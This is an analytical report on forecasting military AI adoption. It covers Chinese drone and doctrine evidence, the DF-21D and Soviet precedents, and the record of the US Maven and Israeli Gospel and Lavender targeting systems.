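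With hardware, the patent often comes first. An engineer may patent a new engine or wing years before a factory can build it, so a patent can give early warning, though some warnings will be false because some patented designs are never built. For software that anyone can download, the earliest warning is the release.

### What the civilian drone industry adds

The same reasoning applies to drones, whose parts often reach civilian customers first. In the study that described CETC's 96-drone swarm, the Foreign Policy Research Institute recommends using data from China's civilian drone makers and research institutes to judge what the Chinese military might be able to do later. The institute pays particular attention to batteries, in which China leads the world. A battery that stores more energy at the same weight lets a drone fly farther or carry more.

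Sales figures can show whether a battery works, which patents can't, because customers seldom keep buying one that doesn't. An analyst can also buy one and measure it. If a Chinese firm starts selling a pack with 30 per cent more energy at the same weight, small military drones could fly roughly 30 per cent longer as soon as they are fitted with it, even if no tender mentions the change. Laboratory results deserve less weight. The institute cites a May 2026 scientific article on lithium-sulfur batteries, but the dramatic gains it describes depend on the researchers' theory being correct.

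Civilian data are a much better guide to what the PLA could have than to what it will choose. Most improved batteries will go into cars and phones, and DJI sold quadcopters for years before armies in Ukraine used them on a large scale. The institute also follows work on data links, stealth coatings and defences against false navigation signals. Of these, the coatings are probably the best evidence of military intentions, since civilian drones such as crop sprayers don't need to avoid radar.

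## Chinese doctrine on AI-assisted command

Whether a Chinese brigade would let software choose its targets depends partly on how much its officers may decide for themselves. There is a great deal about this in Chinese military writing and little in patents and tenders, but the PLA keeps most of its real doctrine secret. When Sam Bresnick reviewed Chinese journals for CSET in 2024, the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for fighting with AI. Foreign analysts work from speeches, textbooks, newspaper essays and journal articles, most of which are not binding on the PLA.

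### Which texts carry authority

| Text | Who issues it | What it can commit the PLA to |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches and party congress reports | Xi Jinping, head of the party and the military | Priorities, which affect budgets and careers, but rarely a particular system |
| Defence white papers | The government's information office | Very little |
| Regulations and operational outlines | The Central Military Commission, which runs the PLA | Procedures that units must follow |
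| Academy textbooks | The Academy of Military Sciences and the National Defence University | What senior officers learn |
| *PLA Daily* commentary | Officers and academics, in the Commission's newspaper | Nothing from a single essay; an official position if repeated for years |
| Journal articles | Researchers and engineers | Nothing |

The Commission sets China's formal strategy in its "military strategic guidelines". These are the most authoritative source, but the table omits them because the Commission has not published them in recent years. White papers are a poor substitute. Chang Ching writes, in a guest post for a series on Chinese military strategy, that these papers do not direct the PLA's force planning. A five-year plan is better evidence because funding tends to follow it. Under the plan for 2021 to 2025, the military was to speed up its use of AI.

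Regulations are binding, but they often require less than a foreign reader expects. *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare* (Tang, 2026) describes rules on military theory that took effect in March 2026. They require units to report problems that existing theory doesn't solve, and panels that include potential users to judge new research. The rules commit the PLA to a way of producing doctrine, not to any AI system. Official commentary on the rules also complained of theorists who set their own agendas and exaggerate their results, which is a reason to treat their earlier writing with caution.

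The best-known textbook is *Science of Military Strategy*. Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University compared its 2017 and 2020 editions in the Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*. He describes it as teaching material for senior officers, not doctrine "per se". Its writers probably had access to secret documents, though, so differences between editions can reveal a change in official thinking. A companion volume, *Science of Campaigns*, covers the level of war at which a commander would use most targeting software. RAND researchers, quoted in Taiwan in Perspective's *People's Liberation Army Textbooks* (2015), considered it among the most authoritative public sources on that level. Its last edition dates from 2006, well before modern AI. In 2020 the Commission issued a new outline for joint operations, which is probably closer to real doctrine,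 but the Commission has not published the text.

Most published views on tactics are "just opinions, not statements of PLA intentions", as Strategic Study India's *Observations on PLA Studies* (2015) puts it.

Foreign readers' most common mistake is to place a text too high in this ranking. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) treats the 2020 strategy textbook as a "decisive doctrinal turn" that makes AI-enabled war the dominant model of future conflict. The passages Wuthnow quotes are more cautious, and still describe "informationized local wars", fought with networks and precision weapons, in which AI is becoming "steadily more apparent". The introduction to *PLA Daily Translation*, an English version of an essay on human-level AI, makes a similar mistake about an author. It lists the achievements of Hu Xiaofeng, a retired general who designed the PLA's first large computer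 wargame, and concludes that when he writes about such AI "it is not futurism". His career shows that he knows the subject, but not that anyone has adopted his views.

*PLA Daily* also prints conflicting opinions, which can't all be policy. An analyst could support almost any forecast by quoting a single article. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) covers about 370 theory articles from 2023, including 132 on military AI, 40 of them on decision-making. One argument was that AI could surpass most commanders, because language models get high marks in American law and biology exams. Other writers that year argued that people would remain the supreme rulers of the battlefield.

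### What the ideas would require

Chinese writers divide military modernization into three overlapping phases. In a mechanized force, a truck tows the gun. In an informatized force, the gun's crew receives target coordinates over a data link. In an intelligentized force, software might recommend which target to hit and which gun should fire. CSET found the official definitions purposefully vague, so almost any software purchase can count as progress.

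Two ideas about how to fight make the term more specific. In system destruction warfare, a commander treats the enemy as a network and attacks the parts on which the rest depend. Suppose an air-defence system has ten radars, and two relay stations carry all their data to the launchers. Destroying both relays would cut the launchers off from all ten radars, while destroying one radar would remove only a tenth of the data. Multi-domain precision warfare extends this approach. According to the Pentagon's 2022 report on China, the PLA began discussing it in 2021 as a "core operational concept" for using AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in the American system quickly, then striking them with the best-placed forces, including cyber and space units.

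A headquarters that wanted to fight this way would need at least five kinds of decision-support system:

| Task | Software | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Map the enemy's network | Analysis of which parts matter most | Intelligence on radars, data links, depots and command posts |
| Follow the parts that move | Fusion of satellite, radar and sonar reports | Fast links and common data formats |
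| Choose targets and weapons | A planner covering all the services | Honest reports of its own units' readiness |
| Predict the result | Combat simulation | Realistic data from war or exercises |
| Check the damage | Comparison of new and old images | Fresh images within minutes |

The third task shows why staff would want help. If the enemy has 100 important sites and there are only enough missiles to hit five, there are about 75 million possible target lists. Software can rank them quickly, but the quality of the ranking depends on how accurate the map of the network is.

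Published writing and purchases both fit this list. Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) describes Chinese interest in AI that would find vulnerable points and recommend groups of strikes, and the PLA has issued tenders for several of these kinds of decision-support software. Still, almost any military with long-range missiles would want the same five tools. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul reposted by QOSHE, notes that some PLA requests closely resemble an American programme to link sensors and weapons across the services. Doctrine is more useful here for predicting who will get the software. It concerns plans for a whole campaign, so the natural user is a theatre headquarters, and a battalion would have little use for most of the software.

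### What Chinese experts doubt

Bresnick's review includes 59 articles on obstacles, of which PLA affiliates wrote 20 and defence-industry researchers wrote 16. The problems they describe apply to every row of the table above.

The most concrete concerns Chinese military writers raised about AI-assisted command were about data. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy noted that the military still records some data on paper and seldom digitizes it. Others pointed out that China has no recent combat data and that its exercises lack the scale and intensity of a war, so a model trained on exercise data may behave differently in a real battle. Even data from a real war would be hard to label, because the enemy would be trying to deceive whoever collects it.

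Networks were another problem. Some authors said it was often "impossible" to send information from a single drone or vehicle to a processing centre in real time. Video uses a lot of bandwidth, and jamming cuts the links. Swarms are even harder because every drone has to keep exchanging data with the others instead of taking commands from one operator.

Authors complained that testing has high costs and lacks standards, and pointed out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. These limits on testing add to the problem of trust. If software recommends a strike and can't explain why, a commander has to accept the recommendation blindly or check it by hand, which takes up most of the time the software saved.

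These writers were not trying to flatter the PLA, but some had something to gain by criticising it. An engineer who reports that Chinese sensors are inadequate may be asking for money to build better ones, and a sensor-industry official in the review did ask for state funding. Bresnick also counted some recommendations as evidence of weakness, reasoning that it is risky to criticise the PLA openly. That is sensible, but it will sometimes count a routine call for more research as an admission of weakness. The articles also predate ChatGPT's successors and DeepSeek's models, so their remarks about what AI can't do are out of date. However, better models don't solve problems such as records kept only on paper or enemy jamming of radios.

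### How fast the leaders want it

Xi has pressed for military AI since at least 2017, when, according to CSET, he urged the PLA in his speech to the party congress to speed up "intelligentization." Takagi writes that the term did not come up at that congress, so a reader who relied on Takagi would date Xi's public commitment five years too late.

Xi returned to the subject on 30 July 2026, at a study session of the party's Politburo. *Xi Jinping insta al Ejército chino a acelerar el uso militar* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE published in ABC Color, says he urged the military to accelerate its use of AI. The official English account, Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026), says he called for "enhancing" the use of unmanned intelligent technologies to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". Xi clearly wants more military AI, but the official English wording is weak evidence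 that he wants it sooner than before. He also asked for rigorous testing under combat conditions, which the journal authors had said was missing.

Commentary in *PLA Daily* has been more impatient. Liu reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that an April 2026 commentary urged faster integration of AI after the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. From late July the newspaper ran at least four articles about giving frontline commanders more freedom. According to DroneXL, one on 18 October said troops in recent wars had missed opportunities because they needed approval "level by level". On 2 November two air force researchers praised Ukraine's Delta software, which lets a unit that already has the authority strike targets in its assigned area without asking again.

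It is easy to read too much into these four articles. At the rate Takagi found in 2023, the newspaper would have printed more than 100 theory articles in those 16 weeks, so four is a small share. The November article appeared on the page for foreign militaries. The October article, *PLA Daily*'s *善于向“柔性指挥”要战斗力* (2026), is about getting fighting power from "flexible command", but it makes centralised and unified command a precondition. It proposes widening a unit's authority during a sudden threat, narrowing it afterwards, and leaving campaign-level decisions at the top. American analysts doubt that the party will allow officers even that much authority. In PLA units, a party committee oversees major decisions and the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar.

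### What follows from distrust of officers

Most of these analysts agree that China's leaders have limited trust in their officers, but they draw opposite conclusions about how this will affect AI adoption. Bresnick has published both conclusions. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay, he and his colleagues suggest that leaders may use machine advice as an alternative to a "weak, inexperienced officer corps", which would speed adoption. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, he writes that centralised decision-making may make it harder for the PLA to use decision-support systems.

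The case for expecting rapid adoption has become stronger since January 2026, when the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) describes them as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Only two of the Central Military Commission's seven seats are now filled, by Xi and a career discipline inspector, so Xi has an obvious use for a second opinion that does not come from a general. The PLA's culture could also speed adoption. ISW's *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) argues that this culture discourages deviation from high-level directives and so makes adaptation harder. But if the directive is to adopt AI, officers may install it quickly, whether or not it helps them.

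Lim doubts that machines will replace commanders' judgment. He searched about 57,000 *PLA Daily* articles for statements that a human commander keeps the final decision, and found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Part of the increase reflects growth in the number of articles about AI, from 967 to 2,513. As a share of those articles, the statements rose only from about 4.7 to 6.1 per cent. The newspaper has therefore kept to the same position, with only slightly more emphasis, through eight years of growing enthusiasm for AI. Because the Commission controls what the newspaper prints, this consistency is better evidence of an official position than any single essay.

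Lim concludes that Xi may be imposing machine judgment on a military that publicly rejects it. A simpler explanation is that Xi may want advice from machines without wanting them to replace commanders. If he had decided to let software replace commanders, he could have stopped the newspaper from repeating the opposite position, because he chairs the Commission that owns it.

Lim's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to report only good news. If a brigade says that 90 per cent of its vehicles are ready when the true figure is 60, planning software will give it a task it can't carry out. New disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results", so the leadership knows about the false reports, but Lim found no *PLA Daily* article that connected false reporting with military AI. The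 problem affects software that plans operations much more than software that finds ships in satellite images, which doesn't use readiness reports.

The argument for confining AI to higher headquarters is that, under present rules, junior officers such as captains need permission to act on even an excellent recommendation. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots* (2025) contrasts this with Western forces, whose commanders have more freedom to change a plan on the spot. The PLA has also been cautious with its most ambitious experiment, a "virtual commander" that the National Defence University built to lead simulated wars. Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* reports that it is strictly confined to a laboratory.

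The two inferences are compatible because one is about how fast AI arrives and the other is about where. Software can even make central control more practical. Suppose a strike needs approval from four headquarters and each takes three minutes. In those 12 minutes, a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour travels eight kilometres. The party could let the drone crew decide, or it could keep all four approvals and give each headquarters software that cuts its share to 30 seconds, in which case the truck travels about 1.3 kilometres. A party that distrusts its officers would presumably prefer keeping the approvals.

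Theatre and service headquarters will therefore most likely adopt AI-assisted command fairly quickly, while brigades get software that shows them the battlefield and passes requests upward. It would be reasonable to revise this forecast if ordinary brigades ordered targeting software or if battalions struck on their own authority in drills, but not if another essay praised Delta.

### The anti-ship ballistic missile

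Chinese military writing has given good warning of a new weapon at least once. A ballistic missile takes roughly 12 minutes to fly 1,500 kilometres, and an aircraft carrier at full speed can move about 11 kilometres in that time. To hit the carrier, the warhead must therefore find it and steer towards it at the end of the missile's flight. No country had such a weapon in service in 2004, when *Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, a textbook from the PLA's missile force, discussed how to use conventional missiles against carrier groups. Chinese engineers were also publishing papers at the time on guiding a warhead to a moving ship.

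Some American analysts took these texts seriously, and US naval intelligence was publicly discussing the idea by 2004. Admiral Robert Willard, the American commander in the Pacific, said in December 2010 that the missile, the DF-21D, had reached an early operational stage, so a reader of the textbook could have had about six years' warning. China first paraded the missile in 2015.

The textbook was better evidence than a typical essay on future war. The force that would fire the missile had produced the book for its own officers. It concerned a specific target, US aircraft carriers, which mattered to China because the United States had sent carriers towards Taiwan in 1996. The engineers' papers dealt with the hardest part of the problem. As with the armed Predator, engineers were adding to a system already in service, in this case the DF-21 missile.

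The writing was less useful for predicting whether the missile would work in war, which also depends on satellites, radars and data links that can find and track a carrier. Claims that China had hit a moving ship at sea emerged only after a test in 2020. The case is famous because the forecast came true, so it doesn't show how often such textbooks are right.

### The Soviet reconnaissance-strike complex

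Soviet theorists of the late 1970s and early 1980s correctly foresaw how war would change but misjudged which country would get there first. They described a reconnaissance-strike complex, in which sensors would find targets deep behind the front, computers would assign them, and accurate missiles would hit them within minutes. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff until 1984, argued that such conventional weapons were approaching the effect of nuclear ones.

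These were among the most authoritative military writers in the country, so a forecaster who ranked texts by authority would have expected the Soviet army to field the system. The army fielded parts of it, including accurate short-range missiles and automated fire control, but never the whole network. Soviet industry was far behind in microelectronics, and the state collapsed in 1991. That year American forces in the Gulf used an early version of such a system, in which radar aircraft tracked vehicles and missiles could strike far behind the front. Russia came closer decades later, using Orlan-10 drones to find targets for its artillery in Ukraine.

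The Soviet writers were largely describing an American project, Assault Breaker, which was testing such a combination while they wrote. Their work was good evidence of Moscow's worries but not of what Soviet factories could build. The same caution applies to Chinese essays about Delta or the war against Iran, because they partly describe what other countries already have.

China's position today resembles both cases. Its electronics industry is far stronger than the Soviet Union's was, and a headquarters can add a ship-tracking program to its existing computers, as engineers added a new warhead to the DF-21. A planning program that directs all the services against an enemy's whole network is closer to the Soviet complex, because it needs every link to work at once, and the Chinese experts trusted those links least. An analyst should give much higher odds to the adoption of the ship tracker.

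## Targeting software in the United States and Israel

The PLA has asked suppliers for software that finds and ranks targets, but outsiders can't see whether any headquarters relies on it. The United States and Israel have both used such software in recent wars, so a forecaster can start from the outcome and check what the public could have read beforehand. For the American system, Maven, there are memos, contracts and exercise reports spanning almost a decade. For Israel's systems, the Gospel and Lavender, there are hardly any purchasing records, because an intelligence unit builds its own software. But Israeli officers talked about the Gospel more than two years before the Gaza war began in October 2023, so an analyst who read the newspapers could have been better prepared than one who searched for tenders.

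### From drone video to targeting

Maven began with a two-page memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017), which Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, signed on 26 April 2017. In it, Work told a new team to field software that would help analysts review drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. Breaking Defense (2017) published the memo the same month. That October, according to Air University, more than 300 people from companies and universities came to hear what the team wanted. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists soon reported that the military had deployed the technology against Islamic State.

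Someone who read the memo in 2017 could have correctly forecast a tool for video analysts within a year or so. Forecasting today's Maven would have been much harder, because the memo included plans to extend the technology to other intelligence work but did not mention choosing weapons. The Department of Defense said the team's immediate focus was on recognising 38 classes of object.

According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the software currently gathers satellite, drone and other data on one map and draws a yellow box around each possible target. A user can select a target, compare nearby aircraft or guns by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Google, an early partner, left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main supplier.

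### What the Army's exercises showed

Maven became a targeting system largely in the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters whose troops deploy at short notice. The corps's Scarlet Dragon series started in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the headquarters basement, according to the Pentagon. It grew into a regular live-fire event. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* counted at least ten Scarlet Dragon exercises.

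The most informative account is *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET study based on interviews and a visit to one of the exercises. It reports that the corps, with about 20 people, matched the best American targeting cell of the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. This compares an exercise with a war, and practice targets don't hide or shoot back. Army leaders also hoped that units could make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss, but a forecaster should not have recorded that aim as a result.

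Other details in the study were better evidence that Maven would last. Soldiers at first said bluntly that the software didn't work, and later switched off algorithms when they noticed accuracy falling. Scripted exercises like Russia's before 2022 seldom produce such admissions. Developers updated the software in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, so the same staff used it repeatedly. Palantir's engineers also deployed abroad with the corps.

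Senior officers' careers were another clue. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps when the exercises began, went on to lead Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. C4ISRNet reported in August 2024 that he had introduced parts of Maven there. He had seen the software at work and chose it for a headquarters that runs real operations, which is probably stronger evidence than any of the exercise scores.

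### When wide fielding became predictable

Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported the contract that took Maven well beyond the 18th Airborne Corps. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) covers the later order to make it a programme of record, and Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, gives recent user figures. Each event would have supported a different forecast at the time:

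| Date | Public event | Reasonable forecast at the time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Memo on drone video | A narrow tool for analysts | Department of Defense |
| 2018 | Google leaves | Delay, perhaps cancellation | CSIS |
| 2021–2023 | Other services and NATO members join the exercises | Lasting use by one corps; wide fielding possible | Probasco |
| May 2024 | Contract for thousands of users at five combatant commands | Wide fielding likely | Albon |
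| May 2025 | Contract ceiling raised to nearly $1.3 billion | Wide fielding very likely | DefenseScoop |
| March 2026 | Order to create a programme of record | Long-term funding and formal training | DefenseScoop |
| September 2026 | More than 100,000 users | Wide fielding had already happened | Harper |

(A combatant command is a joint headquarters that runs American forces in one region or for one function, such as transport.)

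May 2024 looks more clearly like a turning point now than it did at the time. That August, Probasco still called the system's long-term prospects unclear because nobody had guaranteed its funding. Its programme status was also confusing. Palantir said that Project Maven had become a programme of record in 2023 at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handled the project's image analysis. The targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, did not have that status. Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered that the platform be given it only in March 2026, with a deadline at the end of September. Eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the order as yet to be carried out.

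Every combatant command was already using the platform by the time of Feinberg's memo, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). An analyst who waited for a programme of record would therefore have been about two years late. The Future Combat Systems, by contrast, was a large official programme that never equipped a brigade. Probasco told DefenseScoop that Maven probably grew so fast because it had so little structure. In her view, the new status is mainly an instruction to the services to organise training and maintenance, which makes it better evidence of adoption than of fielding.

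Even in the United States, contract searches would have missed much of this growth, and a search for production contracts alone would have found very little of it. Probasco found that about 70 per cent of the money came through an Army research laboratory's open call for proposals. At least 21 firms took part, many of them as subcontractors, and some started work before they had a contract.

### What contract ceilings and user counts measure

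A contract ceiling is the most that the government may order, and it may order far less. The 2024 contract had a ceiling of $480 million over five years, or $96 million a year if the Pentagon used all of it. Officials raised the ceiling in 2025 in anticipation of future demand, so the increase was a forecast by the buyer. It is unclear how much of the increase was initially for the targeting platform. DefenseScoop says the whole increase was for the Maven Smart System, while CSIS says the Pentagon added work on that system to the contract only in autumn 2025.

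Ceilings can also be too low. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network, which was more than the ceiling on several years of work. Congress can cut a request, but a budget line is firmer evidence than a ceiling.

The number of users has risen quickly. CSIS reports more than 20,000 in May 2025 and cites Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. At that rate, it would have reached about 50,000 in January 2026 and 127,000 in September. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 in September. He linked the growth to the war against Iran, but the earlier trend alone would have produced at least as much.

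The counts don't show how many of these people choose targets. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, so a user may not work on targeting at all. Having an account also doesn't prove regular use. Vincent (2026) reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that the Marine Corps expanded its licences on 1 October, and Terrill (2026) says in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that all Marine Corps commands now have access. This expansion could add thousands of accounts before it changes how anyone works.

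Evidence that Maven has displaced older tools is more useful. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). If staff can no longer go back to the old systems, they probably use Maven routinely. Stanley also says that Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran war, about 340 a day. He runs the office in charge of Maven and has reason to praise it, but large-scale use in a war is the strongest evidence of adoption on this list. The strike figure doesn't show how many targets the software found, or how many of them it identified correctly.

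Forecasts that named Maven's suppliers would have been less accurate than forecasts about the system itself. Google left the project early. Anthropic's Claude later provided Maven's language functions, but in 2026 a dispute over limits on its use led the Pentagon to order contractors to remove it. Anthropic has challenged the order in court. As with the PLA and DeepSeek, it is safer to forecast what a system will do than which company's product it will use.

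### What Israel had said before October 2023

The Israel Defense Forces mentioned the Gospel on their website years before the war. In *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, Brumfiel (2023) cites posts there saying that the system was developed by Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence branch, and won an innovation award in 2020.

In May 2021 Israel fought an 11-day war in Gaza that its military called the first artificial-intelligence war. Ahronheim, in *Israel’s operation against Hamas was the world’s first AI war*, named the Gospel and explained how it worked. The software recommended targets to intelligence staff, who used the recommendations to prepare targets for the air force. She also named two other Unit 8200 programs, one of which warned troops of likely attacks. More information followed:

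- Also in 2021, an officer calling himself "Brigadier General Y.S." published a book in English that proposed a machine to generate thousands of potential targets during a war. AllSides' *‘Lavender’* (2024) carries the later report that he commanded Unit 8200.
- In October 2021 retired American officers described Israel's "man-machine teams" for reviewing targets in JINSA's *Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021).
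- In early 2023 the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, "Colonel Yoav", told a university conference about a system that finds "dangerous people" from a list of known ones, according to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*.
- On 1 March 2023 two Israeli legal scholars, Tal Mimran and Lior Weinstein, analysed such statements in the Lieber Institute's *The IDF Introduces Artificial Intelligence to the Battlefield* (2023).

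By then an outsider could have judged it very likely that Israel would use AI to generate targets in its next war in Gaza. Later accounts often overlook this. For example, IEMed (2025), an overview of Israeli military AI, credits investigative journalists with revealing the Gospel in December 2023, although newspapers had named it in 2021.

The scale was harder to predict because the official figures differed. Colonel Yoav said the AI tools had produced 200 new targets during the 2021 war. An Israeli statement quoted in Defense Mirror's *The Truth About Israel's "Gospel"* says that the military's targeting directorate had produced 100 a day, which would be about 1,100 over the war's 11 days. The larger figure may include targets that officers found by other means. Israel said it struck 1,500 targets, so 200 would be about 13 per cent of that total.

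According to Brumfiel, JINSA's group learned that the military had saved plenty of examples of targets, but not the candidates its analysts had rejected. The software therefore had little data from which to learn what was not a target. This admission, made in 2021, deserved more attention, both as a warning about errors and because, like other admitted failures, it made the officers' claims about using the software more believable.

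### What journalists reported during the war

On 2 November 2023 the Israeli military confirmed that it was using the Gospel in the new war. Just Security quotes the military's claim that its "target factory" had dealt with more than 12,000 targets in 27 days, or about 440 a day, compared with roughly 136 a day in 2021. Nobody outside the military knows how many of the targets came from software. A Washington Post investigation, carried by the NZ Herald, later reported that the military had turned to the Gospel when its prepared list of targets ran low.

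Lavender was the larger surprise. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli publication, reported that the program scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. It had listed as many as 37,000 people, according to Democracy Now!'s summary of the report. In an excerpt published by Longreads (2024), one intelligence source said officers spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 people in about 206 hours. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cites a reported error rate of 10 per cent, which would mean about 3,700 people were listed by mistake if it applied to the whole list.

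The military disputes much of this. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. An article in *JUSTICE*, a Jewish lawyers' journal, argues that the Gospel supports human judgment and that Israeli procedures always require a trained analyst to identify the target. Both sides accept that a person approves each target but disagree about how much that person checks. +972's sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't verify the error rate. But the denial is hard to reconcile with Colonel Yoav's talk, in which he described a tool that found dangerous people within seconds. That tool may have been Lavender or a closely related system.

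Before the war, no public evidence suggested that reviews of targets would take 20 seconds. JINSA's officers had praised Israel in 2021 for watching some targets for hours so that civilians could leave. A forecaster who relied on their report would have predicted the technology correctly but badly misjudged how the military would use it. Even after the first wartime reports, RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* judged it unlikely that Israel had software as sophisticated and autonomous as journalists described. If +972's account is right, the software had so much influence because people checked its output less, which required no technical advance.

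### Why the Gospel left no tenders

Unit 8200's soldiers wrote the Gospel themselves, so the military had no tender or winning supplier to announce. Their pay came from the personnel budget. Ahronheim reports that the military adapted technology already on the civilian market, but an order for ordinary servers or software need not mention targeting. Colonel Yoav said his unit updated its system about 150 times during the 2021 war, which would have been impossible if each update had needed a contract.

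Unit 8200 had little reason to seek patents either. Patents protect against commercial rivals, and the unit wasn't selling the program. An application would also have made the method public, so Hamas could have read it. Development could therefore continue in secret for about a decade, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the Washington Post investigation.

Maven took almost as long, but the Pentagon needed companies with the right engineers, and their involvement produced public evidence. Companies announce contracts to investors and advertise for staff, and Google's employees protested in public. Soldiers in an intelligence unit can't do that, and Israel's military censor can stop journalists from reporting what they learn. The difference is one of degree, since the Pentagon also keeps secrets. When DefenseScoop asked how the 2026 transfer of Maven differed from the one in 2023,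 an official declined to comment, citing operations security.

### How tender searches distort comparisons

Suppose two countries each field ten targeting systems. The first buys eight from companies and builds two itself, while the second buys two and builds eight. Even a perfect search of tenders would find only eight systems in the first country and two in the second, because tenders don't cover the systems a country builds itself. The first country would therefore seem four times as advanced.

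The bias also affects base rates. Researchers who study only systems that began with a tender will leave out the Gospel, so they won't count it as a false negative. In-house systems may also succeed more often than purchased ones, since the developers work beside the users, but researchers can't test that with a study based on tenders. A fairer comparison would start with the software that armies used in wars and exercises, then look back for the records each system left. Analysts can't do this yet for China, whose forces have fought no recent war. The PLA's tenders show what it wants from outsiders but reveal much less about the software its intelligence units write for themselves.

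### Other traces

Several other kinds of record could have reduced the miss, though they vary in value:

| Trace | What it could show about Israel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Officers' books and talks | Purpose, unit and combat use | Officers like to boast |
| Multiyear plans | Intention to expand the target list with AI | No system named |
| Prizes | Which unit had done valued work | The project may stay secret |
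| Cloud contracts | Growing computing capacity | Civilian offices use it too |
| Job advertisements | Skills a contractor needs | Unit 8200 relies heavily on conscripts |

The military's multiyear plan, Momentum, was public, and The Jerusalem Post's *The AI game changer* reported that it aimed to use AI to "significantly increase its target bank". That is almost as specific as a budget line for the Gospel, and an analyst could have combined it with the officers' statements. Prizes were less specific. Israel Hayom (2021) reported in July that Unit 8200 had shared in a national defence award for classified projects. Artificial Weapons, an undated website and a weak source, names a cloud contract, Project Nimbus, under which Google and Amazon provide computing to the Israeli state. An analyst could have inferred from the contract that Israel had the capacity for such software, but not what the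 military ran on it.

Some people used the officers' statements at the time. *How Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming Israeli Intelligence Collection* (Siman-Tov, April 2022) drew on the Unit 8200 commander's ideas and concluded that machines would not replace people in intelligence decisions for the foreseeable future. Mimran and Weinstein called the rush to adopt AI "premature", as Fox News reported before the war, and worried that the software could not explain its recommendations. But they were examining the legal risks of tools already in use. Nobody seems to have used the same evidence, or job advertisements and cloud contracts, to make a dated forecast of how many targets the software would supply in the next war.

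## How to weigh records that disagree

The cases so far come from different countries and decades, but an analyst could have looked for the same four kinds of record in each. The table compares what was public with what happened. A dash means no record of that kind mattered much to the forecast.

| Case | Purchases and budgets | Patents and papers | Doctrine and official plans | Trials and exercises | Outcome |
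|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet reconnaissance-strike complex | Secret | – | Strong support, late 1970s and early 1980s | – | Parts fielded, never the whole network |
| American deep-strike drone | Funded until 2006 | – | Goal for 2010, set in 2000 | Demonstrators flew | None in service by 2010 |
| Armed Predator | Large budgets after 2001 | – | Congress for it in 1996, Pentagon against | Missile test, February 2001 | In combat by autumn 2001 |
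| Future Combat Systems | Funded from 2003 | – | Central to Army plans | Wargames, small experiments | Cancelled in 2009 |
| Chinese anti-ship ballistic missile | Secret | Guidance papers, about 2004 | Textbook, 2004 | – | Early operational stage by 2010 |
| Uran-9 robot | Quantity undecided, October 2021 | Critical talk, 2018 | – | Success at Zapad-2021 | No verified combat use in Ukraine |
| FPV drones in Ukraine | Volunteers' appeals first, large state contracts later | – | Very little before 2022 | – | Made in millions by 2024 |
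| Maven | Contract for thousands of users, May 2024 | – | Memo, 2017 | Corps exercises from 2020 | Over 100,000 users by September 2026 |
| The Gospel | None | None | Officers' talks and book, 2021–2023 | Used in the 2021 Gaza war | Large-scale use from October 2023 |
| DeepSeek in the PLA | Tenders from early 2025 | Patents on older models, filed 2024 | – | – | Unknown in combat units |
| PLA drone swarms | Tender, 2023–2024 | – | *PLA Daily* essay, March 2026 | University test, January 2026 | No brigade known to have one |

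The forecasts of the 1990s have no row because Kott and Perconti scored whether a technology existed, not whether an army had fielded it.

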